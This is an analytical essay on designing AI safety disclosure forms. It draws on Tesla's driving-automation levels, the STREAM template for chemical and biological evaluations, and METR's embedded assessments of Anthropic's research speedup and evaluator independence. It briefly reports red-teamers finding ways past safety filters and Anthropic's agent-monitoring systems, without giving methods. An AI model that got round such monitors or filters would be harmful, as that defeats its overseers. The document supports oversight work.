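A manufacturer assigns a feature's J3016 level according to what it designed the feature to do. J3016 sets no performance test, so a feature designed for a driver who watches the road the whole time is Level 2 however well it drives.

California attached legal duties to these levels. Its testing rules, which do not cover Level 2, require a company that tests a Level 3, 4 or 5 car on public roads to get a permit, report collisions within ten days, and report each year how often the automation disengaged.

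In October 2020, Tesla began giving some customers software that steered and braked on city streets, which it sold as "Full Self-Driving". In letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) late that year, Tesla classed the feature as Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it, and said it expected the finished version to be Level 2 as well. The DMV initially agreed that its rules for autonomous vehicles did not apply.

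Two cars can make the same left turn, each with a person at the wheel ready to take over, and face different reporting rules. The first is a prototype robotaxi that counts as Level 4 because its maker intends it to drive alone one day, and the company must report it if the test driver has to step in for safety. The second belongs to a Tesla customer with no training as a test driver. If she has to step in, the testing rules don't require anyone to tell the state.

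In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. In December 2025, in a separate case about advertising, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" was misleading. The levels had not stopped Tesla from describing the same product as driver assistance to the regulator and as something close to a self-driving car to customers.

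There is still a good case for the levels. In 2016 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, replaced its own scale with SAE's, which gave engineers and officials at least a shared vocabulary. Design intent is also a sensible basis for describing roles, because a road test can measure how well a car drives but not whether its maker expects someone to be watching. The levels did not force California to exempt Level 2. In 2021 NHTSA used the same levels when it ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes, including some involving Level 2 systems.

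California's mistake was to make a legal duty depend on a label the manufacturer chose. The state could have based the duty on something an outsider can observe, such as whether the car steers and brakes by itself on city streets.

AI has a similar problem with the term "internal deployment", which means a developer's own use of its models. Earlier papers defined it as use exclusively within the company, so a developer could take a model out of the category by also selling it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define it by the work the model does. A model counts, whether or not customers can also use it, if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the systems that run other models.

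### Rewriting one question

Many of the Hiroshima questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?". A company can truthfully answer "yes" to "Does your organisation conduct red-teaming?" if one employee spent an afternoon attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The fields below, shown with invented answers, are harder to satisfy with so little work.

| Field | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Who tested? | Two employees and three specialists from an outside firm |
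| For how long, and when? | 120 hours over three weeks, ending nine days before release |
| With what access? | The release version, and a version trained not to refuse requests |
| What did they find? | 14 ways past the filter on biology questions, four of them reliable |
| What changed? | The developer retrained the filter; one of the four still works occasionally |
| If any field is blank, why? | Nothing blank |

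The dates let a reader judge whether anyone could have acted on the results. The fifth field is the most valuable because it records a decision. A developer may answer "nothing", but will find it awkward to do so after listing four reliable attacks.

Real red-teaming exercises can fill these fields. An entry in METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That description covers the tester, the time, the target and the findings, but not what changed as a result. Charnock and colleagues describe a case that includes what changed. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK and US government testers non-public versions of their safety filters, the testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

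The longer form takes more work, and a precise list of successful attacks would be useful to attackers. A company can also report 120 hours of bad testing. But readers can at least ask why five people needed 120 hours, which they couldn't do if the company had only answered "yes".

### STREAM, a template for biological and chemical tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) have already published a template like this. Their *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for reporting how a model performs on benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. They call it a standard, but no standards body has approved it, and in practice it is a reporting template with a marking scheme. They revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

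The criteria cover what threat a test concerns, how its makers built and graded it, how the testers got the model to do its best, how the model scored, how people scored, and what the developer concluded. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For instance, a report meets the minimum on example questions if it prints one question with a sample answer, blacking out anything dangerous. To earn the full point, it must also state whether the question was typical of the test.

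McCaslin and colleagues tried to make STREAM hard to satisfy with empty text. They rejected vague prompts such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?" in favour of specific ones, such as whether the report describes the question-writers' experience. The information must also be in the report itself, so a link to another paper does not count. Perhaps the most useful criterion is whether the report states which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before running the test. A developer that sets a threshold of 60% in advance cannot easily claim afterwards that a score of 75% is reassuring.

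STREAM measures only how well a test is reported, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using a score to judge whether a model is safe.

#### What happened when researchers applied it

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed available. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives (for example, a test has either human or automatic graders), so at most 23 applied to any one test.

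| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so the developers could have improved a good deal by copying one another. For example, all three used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave the margin of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human experts' scores. No report met the other seven criteria, which included printing an example question and specifying what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

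The virology test also shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later ran their harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between good models. OpenAI did state which format it used, and the makers had not yet published their recommended one, so OpenAI was hardly hiding anything. But a reader who saw only the two 59% scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

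These results are a baseline. The three developers wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison cannot show whether STREAM changes what developers write, let alone what they test. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. They sent their marks to the companies for comment and published their reasons, but someone outside the project might mark the reports differently. A second round of marking, using reports from 2026, would be more informative, especially if it compared developers that had used the template with those that had not.

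### Reporting on models that the public cannot use

STREAM assumes that a developer writes a report when it releases a model. But a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before release, or never release it. California's law requires summaries of the risk from such use, and the EU code calls for a description of the use, but neither specifies which facts to include.

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions on the models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. They would have developers answer whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, since a developer that reports only significant changes has to decide for itself what is significant. They also pick out four questions that they think give the most benefit for the least burden:

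- What worrying behaviour does the developer watch for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the best designed because its answer is a number that readers can follow over time. If the share of changes that experts review falls from 90% to 40% in six months, people are seeing less of how the company builds its models. The question still needs a definition of "change". If a developer makes 1,000 changes in a quarter and experts review 900, the share is 90%, but the other 100 might include every large change that an AI agent made overnight. Asking separately about changes written by AI would help.

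"What safeguards apply?" has the same weakness as the Hiroshima questions. A developer can answer it by listing safeguards without revealing whether they work. Charnock and colleagues ask how the developer has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and that question deserved a place among the four more than this one did.

Asking how many internal deployments were running at once, and for how long, was considered but given a lower priority. Nobody has yet reported a trial of the questions, and the burden on developers is unknown.

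### Other choices in designing a form

Definitions tied to a measurement make it easier to see when two companies disagree. But they become outdated quickly, and as the virology test showed, the same number can mean different things under different settings. A qualitative definition lasts longer but lets each company interpret it as it likes. A workable compromise is to define the ability in words and list the tests that currently count as evidence in a dated annex, which can be updated without changing the definition.

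Whether anyone will read the answers matters more than the number of items. STREAM has 18 criteria for each test and five for the report as a whole, so a developer reporting seven tests would have to cover up to 131 items (7 × 18 + 5). McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of them. Still, the ARRIVE trial suggests that long checklists can fail when nobody checks them. A regulator with two staff would do better to ask ten questions and read the answers closely, while one with a dedicated team could ask more.

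Fixed fields are better than free text for facts such as dates, hours and scores, but they work badly for a danger that the form's designers did not think of, so a form needs both. The fixed part should come first, because people who begin with an empty page tend to describe their policies.

Requiring a reason for each blank is probably the easiest improvement to make, because a labelled blank is easier to notice than a missing paragraph. "Not applicable" may become the standard answer, but a short list of permitted reasons limits this risk: "not done", "does not apply because ...", and "withheld". Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details without losing marks if an independent body has seen them and confirms this in the report.

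Forms also need version numbers and a date by which someone must review them. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it, and SAE revised J3016 in 2016, 2018 and 2021. Frequent revision makes answers harder to compare across versions, though keeping a core of unchanged items reduces this problem. An enumeration duty could apply to those who write a form as well as to developers. Revision is a harder problem for laws. A law that refers to a dated edition stays out of date until lawmakers amend it, while one that refers to "the latest edition" lets a private body change what the law requires.

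Public answers let competitors, journalists and customers respond, and in the US emissions programme the clear reductions came only after publication. But publishing some answers could do harm. For example, Charnock and colleagues ask developers what share of the computing power they use to run models goes to internal ones. If a company revealed a sudden jump, its competitors might speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. But for now the developer decides which details go where, and it will be tempted to treat embarrassing facts as sensitive.

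### Checking what a developer reports

Charnock and colleagues think that developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports because a written record can later be used against them. Events at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that this is a bit optimistic and that a report can give the wrong impression without containing a false sentence.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The nonprofit evaluator METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than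 too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

Nobody can measure the speed of AI research to within 2%, so an estimate of 1.97 was no evidence that Anthropic was below its threshold of 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review of the report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic worded its public statement as an answer to "Have you reached the threshold?". A form with fields for the best estimate, its range and the evidence behind it would have left much less room for misleading wording.

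METR had also been making its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of a common capability index, the figure was 1.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the analysis, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks. Even with inside access, METR could not give a precise answer, but it could report how uncertain its estimate was.

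Anthropic had already told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold when METR published its report on 5 November. The next day Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's figures that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on expected progress. METR's published report may have mattered less than the conversations before it, because the company's wording was already moving in that direction and METR's staff had been on site since August. Whether Anthropic now carries out the security work and record-keeping that its policy attaches to the threshold matters more than what prompted the declaration.

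#### Who controls the assessor's text

The terms differed between three pieces of work on Anthropic that METR published from September to November 2026. The first was a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September (METR, 2026). The second was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered the August report. The third was the eleven-week assessment.

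| | Mythos 5.1 evaluation | Misalignment review | Eleven-week assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR had | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| What Anthropic could do to the text | Review and edit it | Redact it or block publication | Redact non-public information |
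| What happened | METR approved the final wording | No redactions; minor changes of wording | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

The only arrangement in the table that led to redactions is also the one that gave METR the most freedom. An assessor who sees only a finished report learns little confidential information that might need redacting, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of independence.

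METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. As with a labelled blank, readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR about what it showed.

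In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all. He suggested that Congress should demand the full version. This seems better than either publishing everything or trusting one nonprofit, because a legislature or regulator could check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

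Anthropic made the new terms public on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff work in the company's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, which can matter as much as redactions if the model is released in the meantime.

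#### Are these assessors independent enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. Gyges says that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that METR shares a building with some of those people. Gyges's main objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

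The last point is hard to answer. A company that can end the arrangement has some influence over what the assessor writes, even if it never comments, because the assessor can't do its work without access. But METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work beyond free use of its models, and it publicly questioned the company's account seven weeks after Gyges wrote. That is decent evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings, though not that it could make Anthropic act on them.

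METR had also shown earlier in the year that a review can improve a developer's argument. Anthropic's February report had concluded that the risk from automated research was low. In May METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. The case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and such surveys are unreliable, as METR explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of research speeding up a lot before AI could fully automate it, which is close to what happened next. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR reviewed the planned version as well, but there is no sign that the review led to changes in a model.

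Some safeguards for independence don't need a law. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, publishes its own report or statement beside the company's where it can, so that nobody quotes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections and keeps a dated log of changes to its practices. These steps would make an unannounced edit easier to spot, though they wouldn't stop a company from ending the relationship.

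#### Reviews of whether a company kept its promises

In its reviews, METR mostly checks whether a developer's claims about risk are right. In a *third-party compliance review*, a reviewer would check more narrowly whether the company did what its own safety framework promises. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal for such reviews by Aidan Homewood and colleagues. For each commitment in the framework, the reviewer would look at internal records and interview staff to see whether the company had kept it.

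A reviewer assessing GPT-5.3-Codex before its release would have had to decide the disputed question of whether the misalignment safeguards applied. OpenAI would then have discovered the ambiguous wording while it could still fix it or add the safeguards. Such reviews could also reassure a company's board, which may otherwise depend on what managers choose to tell it.

The main objection is that a framework can be so vague that almost any conduct complies with it. A reviewer could certify that a developer had kept risk at "acceptable levels" without learning anything, and the clean review would then make a weak framework look strong. Reviewers could reduce this problem by reporting which commitments the developer had kept, which it had broken, and which were too vague to check.

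Companies may be franker with a reviewer who promises to keep the findings confidential, but then readers learn nothing and the company has less reason to fix what the reviewer finds. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the verdict on each commitment and keep the supporting records private, but let a regulator inspect them.

Reviews of single companies also cannot show how those companies compare. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made a related point about the Anthropic arrangement, saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. METR has taken a first step toward such a comparison by examining the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single assessment. A team that puts the same questions to four companies can notice when two of them use the same word differently, which is difficult for a reader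 who has only the companies' own reports.
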